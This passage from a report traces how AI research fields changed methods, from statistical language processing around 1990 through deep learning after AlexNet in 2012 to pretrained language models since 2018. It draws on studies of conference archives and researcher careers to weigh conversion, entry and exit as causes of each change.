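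The method needed shared data. In 1989 IBM gave away its matched French and English sentences from the Canadian parliament. The Linguistic Data Consortium, set up in 1992 at the University of Pennsylvania with DARPA's help, began distributing such collections. The best known is the Penn Treebank, released in 1993, a set of sentences whose grammatical structure people marked by hand. Jelinek had earlier commissioned a treebank in England. He insisted that intelligent native speakers mark the sentences, because he wanted quantity and expected their mistakes to cancel out.

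With a treebank, anyone can score a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence. If the treebank marks ten phrases in a passage and the parser marks eight, six of them correctly, the parser has found 60% of the true phrases, and 75% of the phrases it marked are correct. Two researchers with opposite theories of grammar can run their parsers on the same sentences and see which scores higher.

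This changed what counted as a result. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. The oldest remembered a small community in which everybody knew everybody. DARPA supplied "patient money" with no promised deliverables, and people judged a system by watching a demonstration and being amazed that a machine could do it. After the Penn Treebank, one said, "the climb started". One interviewee credited the yearly metrics to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. DARPA had already run yearly tests of systems that answered questions about airline flights from 1990 to 1994, so the practice began before him, but he may have extended it to projects that had not been tested this way.

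### The topics in the archive

In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), Hall, Jurafsky and Manning measured the change in some 12,500 papers from the archive. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates what fraction of each paper's words belongs to each topic. They ran it with 100 topics, kept 36 that made sense, wrote seed words for ten more, and ran it again starting from those 46. A topic's strength in a given year is its average share across that year's papers.

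The topic labelled "probabilistic models" began to rise around 1988. Statistical translation later grew as older methods declined. Research on meaning fell steeply from 1978 to 2001, even though the count included newer kinds of work on meaning, such as telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word.

They also looked at the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on probabilistic models and on classification. Six were about speech or had authors who had published on speech before, some of them from IBM and AT&T. Five appeared at COLING, the conference whose reviewer had dismissed IBM's method, and only one at the ACL's annual meeting. The sample is small, but it suggests that people trained outside the field brought the method in, and that they first found an audience away from the field's main meeting.

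Another conference, EMNLP, grew out of a workshop on very large collections of text and began with a narrow statistical focus. By 2006 its mix of topics was nearly the same as the ACL meeting's, because EMNLP had broadened and the ACL meeting had taken up much of what once set EMNLP apart.

A topic model measures vocabulary, so a paper attacking probability would probably count towards the probabilistic topic, whose leading words include "model", "data" and "number". The rise is too large for such papers to explain much of it, but it doesn't show whether the people writing about probability in 2000 were the same people who wrote about grammar in 1985.

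### The people in the archive

Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, took up that question with about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors, leaving out everything before 1980. They too ran a model with 100 topics, and two senior researchers discarded 27 that had no real subject. They counted an author as working on a topic in a given year if at least a tenth of one of the author's papers that year was about it. For each year they counted the people who had published in both topics of each pair, then compared the resulting tables between years. Grouping years with similar tables produced four periods.

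| Period | What people worked on | Share of authors who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | Language understanding, grammars, parsing, dialogue | Fairly low |
| 1989–1994 | Tasks in US government evaluations | Jumped |
| 1995–2001 | No stable pattern | Fell, but stayed above the 1980s level |
| 2002–2008 | Statistical translation, parsing, information extraction, sentiment | Rose to its highest level |

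The government programmes of the second period brought together groups that had been separate. Speech recognition belonged mainly to electrical engineering, while language processing was closer to linguistics and symbolic AI. DARPA held a joint workshop for the two every year from 1989 to 1994 and strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to attend. DARPA also supported the Message Understanding Conferences, which people could attend only if they entered a system that filled in a form about an event from a news report or message. Hall and colleagues found a spike in speech papers in exactly the years of the joint workshops.

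Anderson and colleagues then followed authors from one three-year window to the next. In the early 1980s people moved mostly between language understanding and classic linguistic topics. Around 1990 they moved into the government tasks. Some people who had worked on the Message Understanding Conferences went on to methods of evaluation, and others to finding the names of people and places in text, one of the first tasks in which programs learned from examples labelled by linguists. By the 2000s authors were moving from the early probabilistic tasks to statistical parsing, and then to statistical translation. These flows count anyone who published on one topic in the first window and another in the second, so they include people who added a new topic and kept the old one.

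Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989, half were speech researchers. Sixteen of those 25 never published at the ACL's conferences after the evaluations ended, so their arrival and departure followed the programme. The other nine stayed, mostly by moving from speech towards text. They had almost certainly been using statistics before they came. They count as new entrants in the earlier calculation, though they were experienced researchers who had not trained in the field as students.

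Their measure of staying is the number of authors present in both of two time windows divided by the number present in either. If all of a field's 100 authors stay and 100 more arrive, the figure is only 50%. Growth therefore lowers the figure, which makes its rise after 2002 more striking. The main version includes only authors with at least ten papers, which would inflate the figure for the last few years because recent arrivals had no time to write ten. But the trend looks much the same with no minimum.

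This evidence shows that both conversion and entry contributed to the change, but it is not enough to measure the shares due to conversion, entry and exit. That would require knowing how many of the researchers publishing statistical papers in 2005 had written rule-based papers in 1988. If Church and Liberman are right that the conference moved to statistical methods in about ten years, the change was too fast for the approach to have spread only from teachers to their students.

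### Persuaded by scores or selected by funders

Some researchers who came to accept statistical methods have described how they changed their minds. When Bob Moore first heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was so steeped in formal grammar that he was sure Jelinek's approach "could not possibly be useful". About five years later he began meeting Jelinek often at DARPA's workshops and gradually came round, until statistics dominated his own research. Chelba (2010) collected this account and others from colleagues at Google in *Remembering Fred Jelinek*. Kenneth Church was a doctoral student at MIT in the late 1970s when Liberman suggested that he attach probabilities to his rules. Church answered with a joke and a professor's saying, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." He later became one of the leading advocates of statistics.

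These accounts come from obituaries of Jelinek, whose writers were unlikely to attribute changes of view to funding. But the accounts are specific, and in one of them Jelinek was the sceptic. Pereira was working at AT&T on a new way of representing speech models, and Jelinek publicly doubted it. Jelinek became a strong supporter only after Pereira's colleagues used the software successfully in experiments at a summer workshop. Pereira wrote that Jelinek had been right to hold out until the results came in. In each case, a sceptic changed position after encountering the method repeatedly and seeing how it performed.

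The case for selection by funders is also good. Researchers came when the evaluations began, and many left when the evaluations ended. A group that wanted DARPA's money had to enter DARPA's tests, whatever it thought of them, and systems that did fairly well on every sentence scored higher than systems that did something remarkable with a few.

Two facts suggest that funding does not fully explain the change. The early statistical papers came largely from company laboratories, and IBM had pursued the method since 1972 without competing in ARPA's speech project. The method also kept spreading after the programmes of 1989–94 ended. British support for AI in the 1970s, by contrast, fell and returned with little regard to results. Liberman notes that language researchers now use common tasks even when no funder requires them.

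DARPA also specified the test but left the method open, so groups could enter a hand-written grammar. An automatic score on unseen sentences does not depend on who marks it, which leaves little room for the biased judges in the model of false paradigms. It seems that funders decided what evidence would count, and that this evidence then persuaded a large part of the field.

A score could persuade only people who accepted the task. Church and Liberman acknowledge that their side changed the question. The field had been "banging its head" on problems such as links between distant words, and they proposed simpler ones that could be solved with the newly available data, such as labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A score can show which program labels words better, but it won't resolve a disagreement about whether labelling words leads to further progress.

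### Bandwagons, benchmarks and peer review

The people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described a cycle that repeats every few years. A key paper appears, and many researchers apply its method to every task they can find, which several interviewees called picking low-hanging fruit. When the obvious applications run out, researchers turn to the method's flaws, costs and inner workings, until one of them finds something new. Gururaja and colleagues call the two phases exploit and explore.

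Most interviewees had a low opinion of first-phase papers, but these papers are quick to write and likely to succeed, and some people wrote them early in their careers to insure against riskier projects. When asked which of their own papers were of this kind, one interviewee suggested sorting their publications by number of citations. These researchers took up the method, but persuasion played little part. In the second phase, any count of papers would include people who used the dominant method to expose its weaknesses, and they would look like supporters.

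The researchers disagreed sharply about whether benchmarks had helped. Some said that comparing numbers brought people together and let the field drop techniques that were elegant but worked badly. Others missed the field's earlier willingness to take risks and blamed the new culture for denying support to ideas that did not score well at once. Their main example was neural networks, which were out of favour until about 2011. Both sides could be right, because benchmarks are good for comparing finished methods but poor for judging one that needs ten more years of work. Nearly all now found benchmarks insufficient, though many still thought them necessary.

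One interviewee claimed that anybody who tries to break with the current approach gets bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". Most interviewees who complained about reviewing instead blamed the field's growth, which has left much of the reviewing to junior researchers. The archive can't settle the matter because it contains only accepted papers. The 1988 review of IBM's translation work was an attack of this kind on an outside approach, but one hostile review was not enough to keep the approach out. Bad reviews may be more damaging now because, according to several interviewees, young researchers feel pressure to publish often.

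### Those who left

Another interviewee described colleagues from linguistics departments who had left the field because its focus on machine learning alienated them. This is weak evidence about the 1990s, because it is second-hand and came up in complaints about the more recent dominance of deep learning. Gururaja and colleagues have no direct testimony from people who left, because they interviewed only people with at least three publications in the field and, as they acknowledge, their sample consists of people who succeeded and stayed. Nearly all of the interviewees now work in the United States.

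Researchers who left the field after studying how a sentence's meaning follows from its structure could accept that counting words improved speech recognition and still see no reason to take it up. No benchmark measured progress on their question, and Hall and colleagues found that research on meaning was shrinking. A well-known remark from IBM's group was that performance went up every time they fired a linguist. Lee calls such statements rash and argues that a better understanding of language structure could improve the statistical models.

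Such departures, or selective exit, make a field look more persuaded than it is. How much of the 1990s shift came from them is unknown, though high retention after 2002 suggests that most of it was over by then.

Researchers' departures also affect those who enter the field later. Church and Liberman, who helped bring statistics into the field, complained in 2021 that courses were dropping older topics, including traditional linguistics, to make room for current methods. Students on such courses may adopt the dominant approach for good reasons, but they have had little chance to compare it with others.

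## Machine learning turns to deep learning after 2012

Neural networks were as unfashionable in computer vision during the 2000s as they were in language processing. The convolutional network, the type best suited to images, was popular in the 1990s but then lost ground to other ways of classifying pictures. It came back in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of computer vision switched within a year or two to deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers. Machine learning as a whole moved more slowly. The shift to deep learning is the only change of approach in AI for which researchers have followed thousands of individual careers from before the change to well after it.

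### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million pictures labelled by people recruited online. Between 2010 and 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Each program gave five labels for each test image, and it made an error if none was right. Every team used the same training data and was scored on the same test, as in DARPA's speech and language evaluations.

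The leading entries before 2012 worked in two stages. In the first, formulas designed by people turned each patch of a picture into numbers, for example by recording the directions of its edges. In the second, a learning program classified the picture from those numbers. A convolutional network learns both stages. Its first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture and uses the same weights at every position, so a grid that responds to vertical edges will find them anywhere. Each later layer does something similar to the output of the layer below, so it can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Back-propagation adjusts all the weights together.

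Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition under the name SuperVision. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with eight layers and 60 million weights. Many researchers had concluded in the 1980s that networks this deep were too difficult to train. One obstacle was the S-shaped unit used in early back-propagation, whose slope is o(1 − o), where o is the unit's output. At an output of 0.99, the slope is about 0.01, and almost none of the error signal gets through. AlexNet's units passed on positive inputs unchanged and turned negative inputs into zero, so the slope for a positive input was always 1. Networks built this way trained several times faster. To stop the network from memorising its examples, the Toronto group switched off a random half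 of the units in two of the layers each time it presented an image. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards.

AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% often reported for AlexNet comes from a version that also trained on ImageNet pictures outside the contest's training set. The 16.4% came from averaging five networks. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, eight points lower than the runner-up's, even though the runner-up averaged several classifiers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, estimates the uncertainty in each score at about half a point, so the gap was too large to be due to chance.

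The winner's error rate kept falling. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts it at 3.57% in 2015, below a trained person's rate of about 5%, and at 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the task.

### What the doubters asked for

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that at about this time the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers then believed that people had to design these systems by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. A low error rate does not answer the reviewers' objection, because they wanted a different kind of result. Kuhn thought evidence alone might not settle this sort of disagreement over standards.

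Other doubters had said what evidence they would accept. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and by his own account a sceptic, had told Hinton that vision researchers would want to see results on the real-world datasets they used. Networks had already done well on small collections of handwritten digits and tiny pictures, but the vision community considered those toys. ImageNet was a more serious test, and AlexNet's result on it impressed the people who heard it presented at a workshop in 2012. They still argued about how much it meant. Some wondered whether other groups could reproduce it, and whether training might get stuck at poor weights, which Minsky and Papert had also worried about.

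The main argument was about object detection, in which a program has to find each object in a picture and mark where it is. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, set out to settle it on PASCAL VOC, the standard test for detection. Malik was one of the authors. Their program, R-CNN, works in four steps:

1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
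2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size.
3. A network with AlexNet's design, trained first on ImageNet and then adjusted on the smaller detection dataset, turns each region into 4,096 numbers.
4. A simple classifier for each type of object scores those numbers, and the program discards lower-scoring regions that overlap a better one.

On the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN scored 53.7% on the standard measure of detection accuracy, while the best earlier system scored 40.4%. A system that used the same proposed regions as R-CNN but hand-designed features scored 35.1%. This comparison is more informative because the two systems differ mainly in where their features come from. By 2015, R-CNN was the standard design for the best detectors, according to *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* (2015).

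This is one of the clearest cases of persuasion in the history of AI. A named sceptic specified a test in advance, joined the team that ran it, and changed his work after seeing the result. The change was also fairly easy for him. Girshick and colleagues kept the region proposals and final classifiers from earlier vision research and replaced only the step between them, so the team didn't have to abandon what it knew.

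### Converts and newcomers in the contest

The organisers' history lists each team's members, so readers can see whether the same people changed methods. Several groups that had relied on hand-designed features returned with much lower error rates.

| Error rate (%) | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Oxford | – | – | 27.0 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
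| Amsterdam | – | 31.0 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| Tokyo | 44.6 | 36.0 | 26.2 | 24.4 | 18.3 |
| Xerox | 33.6 | 25.8 | 27.1 | – | – |

The categories changed slightly in 2011 and 2012, so only the last three columns are strictly comparable. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman were on the Oxford team in all three of those years. They used hand-designed features in 2012, and came second in 2014 with networks of up to 19 layers. The Amsterdam group switched only partly at first. In 2013 it won the detection contest with a system that relied mostly on hand-designed features and used a network only to adjust the scores. Xerox, which had won in 2011, stopped entering after 2012.

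Many new teams entered the ImageNet contest in 2013. It drew 24 teams that year, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and most of the 2013 entries used deep networks. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that there were no deep entries in 2010 or 2011 and only AlexNet in 2012, but that nearly every entry was deep by 2014.

These lists are complete enough to try the arithmetic from the beginning of this report on real data. One of the six teams in 2012 used a deep network. The official results for 2014 name 32 teams, and for simplicity all of them are counted here as users of deep networks. The share of users rose by 83 percentage points. Only three of the 32 teams, from Oxford, Amsterdam and Tokyo, included anyone from a 2012 team, and none of those three had used a deep network in 2012. The first formula, which weights each group by its share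 of the later field, gives 9 points to conversion, 76 to entry and −2 to exit. The second, which compares entrants with stayers at the later date, gives 100 to conversion, none to entry and −17 to exit. The exit term is negative because the Toronto team, the only one using a deep network in 2012, was absent in 2014.

Both formulas show that all the groups that stayed had converted. But "entry" here means only entry to the contest, so the Berkeley team of 2014 counts as a newcomer even though it included Malik and Trevor Darrell, established vision researchers who had not entered in 2012. The large entry term therefore includes an unknown number of converts, along with teams that had no previous stake in computer vision methods and could download free software and start from a published design.

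A contest also exaggerates conversion because a team that wants to win has to use whatever scores best, even if its members regret it. The scores from Oxford and Amsterdam are therefore evidence only of the methods those teams used, while Malik's public change of view is evidence of what he believed.

### A new conference

In 2013, before most of these results were in, supporters of deep learning founded their own conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Bengio and LeCun (2013), in *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*, wrote that the choice of how to represent data mattered greatly in vision, speech and language, but that people who studied it had "no common venue". They invited work on a broad range of topics, including kernel methods, the main rival to neural networks in the previous decade.

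ICLR's founders also wanted to change how computer scientists publish. In *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, LeCun reported complaints that very selective conferences and double-blind review held back new ideas, and proposed an open archive of papers on which reviewers would comment publicly. The organisers wrote on the ICLR website that friction in the existing system made progress incremental and conferences "somewhat boring". Authors would therefore post their papers publicly before review. The conference also had a track for short reports of new work, meant to carry on the founders' tradition of the Snowbird Learning Workshop.

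The supporters of deep learning who started ICLR were less excluded from established machine learning conferences than LeCun had been from computer vision ones. Their ideas had begun to gain ground in machine learning around 2007, according to Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*. Most of the researchers who published at the first ICLR were not outsiders either. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) found that 65 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences in the previous decade accounted for about two thirds of the submissions and 77% of the accepted papers.

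Those two conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), soon came to resemble the new one, ICLR. Bao and colleagues took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, compared how often they appeared at the three conferences each year, and found that the gaps narrowed steadily. But a wider collection of about 580,000 machine learning papers moved away from ICLR's subjects. The leading conferences changed before the rest of the field, either because reviewers there preferred deep learning or because authors sent the same sort of paper to all three.

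### How Bao and colleagues followed the researchers

For the main part of the study, Bao and colleagues identified 5,359 authors who had published at least one paper at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, and recorded everything they published at those conferences up to 2022. On average, these researchers had been publishing for more than ten years when deep learning took off. Bao and colleagues matched names to people using email addresses, affiliations and Google Scholar profiles. In a manual check of 100 authors, 96 were matched correctly.

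Their central measure is persistence, meaning how closely a researcher's new papers resemble that researcher's own earlier papers. They calculated it as follows for each year in which someone published:

1. Collect the titles and abstracts of the researcher's papers from that year, and of all their earlier papers at the two conferences.
2. Turn each text into a list of 768 numbers with SPECTER2, a language model trained on scientific papers to give similar numbers to related work.
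3. Draw a random sample from the larger collection so that both are the same size. Someone with two new papers and twelve old ones would have two of the old ones drawn.
4. Calculate how similar the two sets are, on a scale from 0 to 100.
5. Repeat the draw 1,000 times and take the average.

The sampling is there because a short collection usually looks less similar to a long one, even when the subject has not changed. The average score was about 41.

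Persistence does not measure whether a researcher used deep learning. The four invented researchers below all publish regularly, and their scores depend only on how far each has moved.

| Researcher | Persistence after 2012 | Uses deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Studied neural networks before 2012 and continues | High | Yes |
| Studied kernel methods, now applies deep networks to the same problems | Lower | Yes |
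| Studied kernel methods, now works on the theory of auctions | Low | No |
| Studied kernel methods and continues | High | No |

Hinton's closest allies would be in the first row, among the most persistent people in the field. Bao and colleagues found slight evidence of this. Researchers whose earlier work was somewhat closer to deep learning published more after 2012 than those a little further away, and were if anything slightly more persistent, presumably because they had less need to move. This does not measure belief. A researcher in the second row may think deep networks are overrated but use them because reviewers ask for them, and one in the fourth may admire them but have no use for them.

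### The price of staying put

Bao and colleagues related persistence to two outcomes. Productivity was the number of papers a researcher published at the two conferences in a year. Impact was the average citation rank of those papers among all papers from the same conference and year, from 0 to 100. They fitted an equation of this form to each outcome:

outcome = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × after + controls + author effect + year effect

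In the equation, "after" is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The controls cover the researcher's results in the previous year and the number, standing and familiarity of their co-authors. Each author has a separate constant, so the equation compares a researcher's years with one another, and lasting differences in talent or training cannot produce the result. This only works for people who published in at least two years, and the main estimate for impact uses 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers.

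For impact, β₁ was −0.002, so persistence (staying close to one's earlier work) had no detectable relationship with citations before 2013. β₂ was −0.177, and from 2013 on, a rise of 0.1 in persistence on the similarity scale went with a loss of 1.77 places in citation rank. The same rise went with about 0.28 more papers a year, only slightly more than the figure of about 0.23 before 2013.

The loss of impact built up slowly. When Bao and colleagues estimated it for each year relative to 2012, it was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and reached 2.8 places per ten points of persistence in 2022. The single-year estimates are imprecise, and only the one for 2022 is clearly different from zero. Persistent researchers showed no sign of falling behind before 2013.

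Some of the penalty reflects working on a subject that is losing popularity. Comparing citations only among papers on the same topic in the same year reduced the penalty by about a fifth. The rest could come from reviewers' and readers' tastes or from differences in quality, and Bao and colleagues say they cannot separate the two.

The effect is modest. A difference of 15 points in persistence, about how far researchers typically were from the average, corresponds to a loss of 2.7 places out of 100. The whole equation explains about 3% of the variation in impact. Two other measures of persistence gave similar losses, of 2.3 and 2.6 places, for a comparable difference. The link with productivity depends much more on the measure. The same difference in persistence goes with roughly 0.4 extra papers a year under the main measure but only 0.08 under one based on topics, which needs no sampling.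 Larger sets of papers may look more alike simply because they are larger, and prolific authors have larger sets.

Hill and colleagues' study of the pivot penalty found that moving further from one's earlier work usually reduces impact. In machine learning after 2012, however, moving further was associated with more impact but fewer papers.

#### A weaker result from comparing different people

Bao and colleagues also compared individual researchers. They divided those still publishing after 2013 by their average persistence in the following years, then paired each persistent researcher with a less persistent one who had similar productivity, citations, co-authors, years in science and closeness to deep learning before 2013. This gave 926 pairs.

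The persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was just under one place lower, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in three. Bao and colleagues attribute the weak result to the design, which gives each person a single label for a whole decade and ignores changes from year to year.

That may be right, but the two results also measure different things. The main result is that a researcher's papers attracted fewer citations in years when the researcher stayed closer to earlier work. This doesn't mean that researchers who generally persisted did worse than those who generally moved, and the direct comparison found little evidence that they did. The main result is also only a correlation, and the people who moved furthest may have been those whose skills transferred best to deep learning, so others might have gained less by moving.

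#### Who moved least

Prolific researchers moved less than others. One more paper in the previous year went with a rise of about three points in persistence. Citation rank mattered much less, since a climb of 50 places went with a rise of less than one point. Researchers in large teams, and in teams whose members had often worked together, also stayed closer to their earlier work.

Bao and colleagues interpret this as established researchers adapting more slowly to deep learning. But their equation covers all twenty years together, with no separate term for the years after 2012. It shows that productive people and settled teams generally tend to stay near their subject, but it does not show whether they resisted deep learning in particular. They also had a good reason to stay, because they were getting more papers accepted that way.

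About 60% of researchers' yearly scores after 2012 fell between 25 and 50, so most people moved a moderate distance. Impact was highest among those who moved furthest, and output was highest among those who moved least. Bao and colleagues suggest that researchers who cared about both settled in between, or that retraining and the habits of funding panels kept them from moving further.

The teams that published after 2012 were at first more experienced than earlier teams, and then took on a growing share of new co-authors. Some established researchers may have learned deep learning from a new co-author, such as a student or colleague.

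### Who left

Researchers who stopped publishing at the two conferences drop out of the data. In 2012, 1,398 researchers in the cohort had at least one paper. The number fell to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015, then rose to 841 by 2022.

Much of the apparent exodus in 2013 comes from the way Bao and colleagues chose the cohort, which includes people whose only paper appeared in 2012 but excludes those who first published in 2013. Because many people publish at a leading conference only once, a group chosen this way will always shrink just after the window closes, even in a quiet period. The further fall to 2015 is harder to explain this way, and it coincides with the years when people would have been learning new methods. The later recovery shows that some of those who disappeared had not left for good.

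The leavers do not resemble Planck's ageing opponents. Bao and colleagues estimated how a researcher's record before 2013 affected the odds of leaving:

| A typical (one standard deviation) increase in | Multiplies the odds of leaving by |
|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.45 |
| Impact | 0.84 |
| Years in science | 0.89 |
| Persistence | 1.09 (could be chance) |

The people who left were less productive, less cited and more junior than those who stayed. The two groups did not detectably differ in how closely they had kept to their own subject. The leavers' earlier papers also received fewer citations than the stayers' in every later year, counting citations from anywhere, not just from the two conferences.

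Persistence before 2013, though, was measured in a calm period and may be a poor guide to how someone reacted to deep learning. Persistence after 2012 can't be calculated for researchers who published nothing after that year, so the study cannot show whether the people who refused to change were the ones who left. It also has no record of rejected papers, so a kernel researcher whose submissions were rejected for three years would look the same as one who left for a job in a bank.

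Researchers counted as leaving may have left only these conferences. Some presumably went to ICLR, although it accounted for 6.8% of the cohort's papers in its first five years. Adding its papers to the data reduced the penalty only slightly. Others may have moved to vision conferences, journals or companies. Bao and colleagues tried to trace 40 leavers through online preprints and gave up, because most searches returned three or more different people.

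The missing researchers could affect the main result, so Bao and colleagues added them back under different assumptions. Assuming that everyone who left kept their pre-2013 impact raised the penalty slightly, from 0.177 to 0.193 places per point of persistence, but the penalty disappeared if they had no impact. The second assumption is extreme, since others still cited the papers of people who left, but it shows that the result depends on what happened to these researchers.

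### Conversion, exit and loss of standing

Azoulay and colleagues found that the death of a leading life scientist opened a subject to outsiders. Bao and colleagues propose that deep learning created a similar opening while the leaders were still in the field, by making their expertise less valuable. Established researchers could go on publishing more than their colleagues while attention moved to other people's work. This would be a third way for a field to change its view, alongside conversion and turnover. A count of authors would barely show it, because the holders of the old view would stay in the field but have less influence.

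The evidence supports a mild version of this idea. Researchers who stayed put lost only two or three places in citation rank, and the loss took most of a decade to appear. By then the conferences had long since turned to deep learning. The loss looks more like a consequence of the field's change than a cause, since researchers who stayed put had no measurable loss in 2013–2015, when the change was fastest. Bao and colleagues also caution that the episode was unusual. Industry helped drive the change, and conferences with yearly deadlines let fashions change faster than journals would.

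The share of NeurIPS and ICML authors who had never published there before was not unusually high in the first few years after 2013, so a surge of newcomers does not explain the early change in what those conferences published. Either existing authors were converting to deep learning, or the usual share of new authors now arrived with different training. The age figures rule out a simple generational explanation, since citation rank barely changed with years in science while productivity rose.

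The records could be used to measure conversion if someone sorted the same authors' papers from before and after 2012 by whether they used deep learning, then applied the arithmetic used above for the ImageNet teams. Bao and colleagues came close when they counted terms such as "neural network" and "dropout" in every abstract, but they used the counts to find typical deep learning papers rather than converts. Until someone does this, the best evidence of conversion comes from computer vision, where the lists of team members are short enough to read by eye.

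## Language models and the influx of new authors since 2018

Deep learning spread from computer vision to language processing within a few years, but at first researchers still built a separate system for each task. A group that wanted to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and find people's names in news reports would collect labelled examples for each task and train two models, often of different designs. Since 2018 most researchers have instead started from a large model that someone else has trained. So many people have joined in that, unlike with the ImageNet contest, lists of team members are not enough to settle who changed the field.

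### One model for many tasks

A language model estimates which words are likely in a given context. IBM's models did this by counting short sequences of words, while the newer ones are neural networks. BERT, which Google released in 2018, uses the Transformer, a network design from 2017 in which every word of a passage can affect how the network represents every other word. Google's researchers hid some of the words in a huge amount of ordinary text and adjusted the network until it was good at filling them in. This stage, called pretraining, needs no labelled examples. Anyone could then train the finished model a little further on a few thousand labelled reviews or marked names. With later models such as GPT-3, users can often skip the extra training and describe the task in a written prompt.

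Researchers also began to rewrite tasks to suit the models. To classify a film review, for example, they could add "The film was" to the end and compare the probabilities that the model gave to "great" and "terrible" as the next word. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces how published papers solved a range of tasks between 2012 and 2021. Researchers switched from one form of solution to another increasingly often, especially once pretrained models appeared.

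The change was fast. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of the papers that entered the ACL Anthology in 2021 cited BERT. Only two other papers have ever passed 20% in a single year. The paper that introduced the Transformer reached 27% in 2021, and GloVe, an earlier way of turning words into numbers, reached 21% in 2019. A paper may cite BERT only for comparison, without using it, but few methods in any field are cited in nearly half of new papers within three years.

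Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, searched the full text of 7,650 papers from ten language conferences. The share that mentioned language models rose from 35% in mid-2020 to 84% in late 2023, or about five points per conference. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found a smaller share and a later rise when they counted papers with "language model" among their keywords at five leading AI conferences. There were fewer than 340 such papers a year up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers at those conferences rose from under 4% to about 19%.

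Part of the later surge reflects a change in vocabulary. Many authors who relied on BERT in 2021 would have listed their task, such as translation, as the keyword rather than the kind of model they used. The keyword counts therefore show when language models became a subject in their own right, several years after they became the usual tool. Translation, once a defining topic of the ACL's main meeting, has stayed flat since 2022.

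The term also came to refer to different models, as BERT lost ground to models that people use through prompts. Someone who fine-tuned BERT in 2020 and wrote prompts for GPT-4 in 2023 had changed methods a good deal, but in a keyword count they would appear to have worked on language models throughout. Zhu and Rzeszotarski also found that by late 2023 the average paper used the general term about 2.7 times as often as its growing popularity alone would predict, while authors named specific models no more often than before. They suggest that authors may be drawing broader conclusions, or may want to use a fashionable term without having stronger evidence.

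Convenience explains some of the adoption. Researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that free software made the dominant models easy to use and everything else harder by comparison. "Things that software makes easy, people are going to do", one said. Several detested Python, the programming language that the shared tools require, but wrote most of their research code in it anyway, a small example of people adopting a practice without believing in it.

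### Half the first authors were new to language research

*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) covers 16,979 papers posted between January 2018 and early September 2023 on arXiv, the public archive where most AI researchers put their papers. Each paper's title or abstract named a language model or used a related term. The researchers checked whether each first author, usually the person who did most of the work, had ever co-authored a paper in arXiv's language section.

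The share of newcomers was 49.5% in 2023, up from 41% in 2022. It had last been that high in 2018, when pretrained models first became useful, and had held steady or fallen in between. Senior people were arriving as well. Among last authors, the share of newcomers rose from 29% to 39%.

The paper's abstract describes these newcomers as coming from other fields of computer science, but its appendix shows that only some of them did.

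| First authors of language model papers, 2023 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper on language processing | 2,796 | 50% |
| Earlier papers, but only in other fields | 1,570 | 28% |
| No earlier paper in the archive | 1,176 | 21% |

A little over a quarter of the first authors had visibly come from other fields, mostly computer vision and general machine learning. About a fifth had no earlier papers on record, and most of those were presumably students. Both figures are approximate because Movva and colleagues matched people by name and looked only at papers posted to the archive, so an engineer with twenty journal articles and no preprints would look like a beginner.

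Some of the 50% with a background in language research were also changing direction. Two thirds of all first authors had never written a language model paper before, but half had written on language processing. So at least 16% had published on language without using the terms on the list, and these are probably the clearest conversions in the data.

The newcomers mostly applied language models to the subjects they already knew, such as images, software and the natural sciences. Those with a background in language research wrote more about how the models work and how to evaluate them. One would expect this pattern, since changing topic takes effort. It also means that who counts as a newcomer depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. A vision researcher who starts using a language model to describe pictures is, in the same paper, a newcomer to language model research and a convert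 within computer vision.

### Continuing and new authors in computer science

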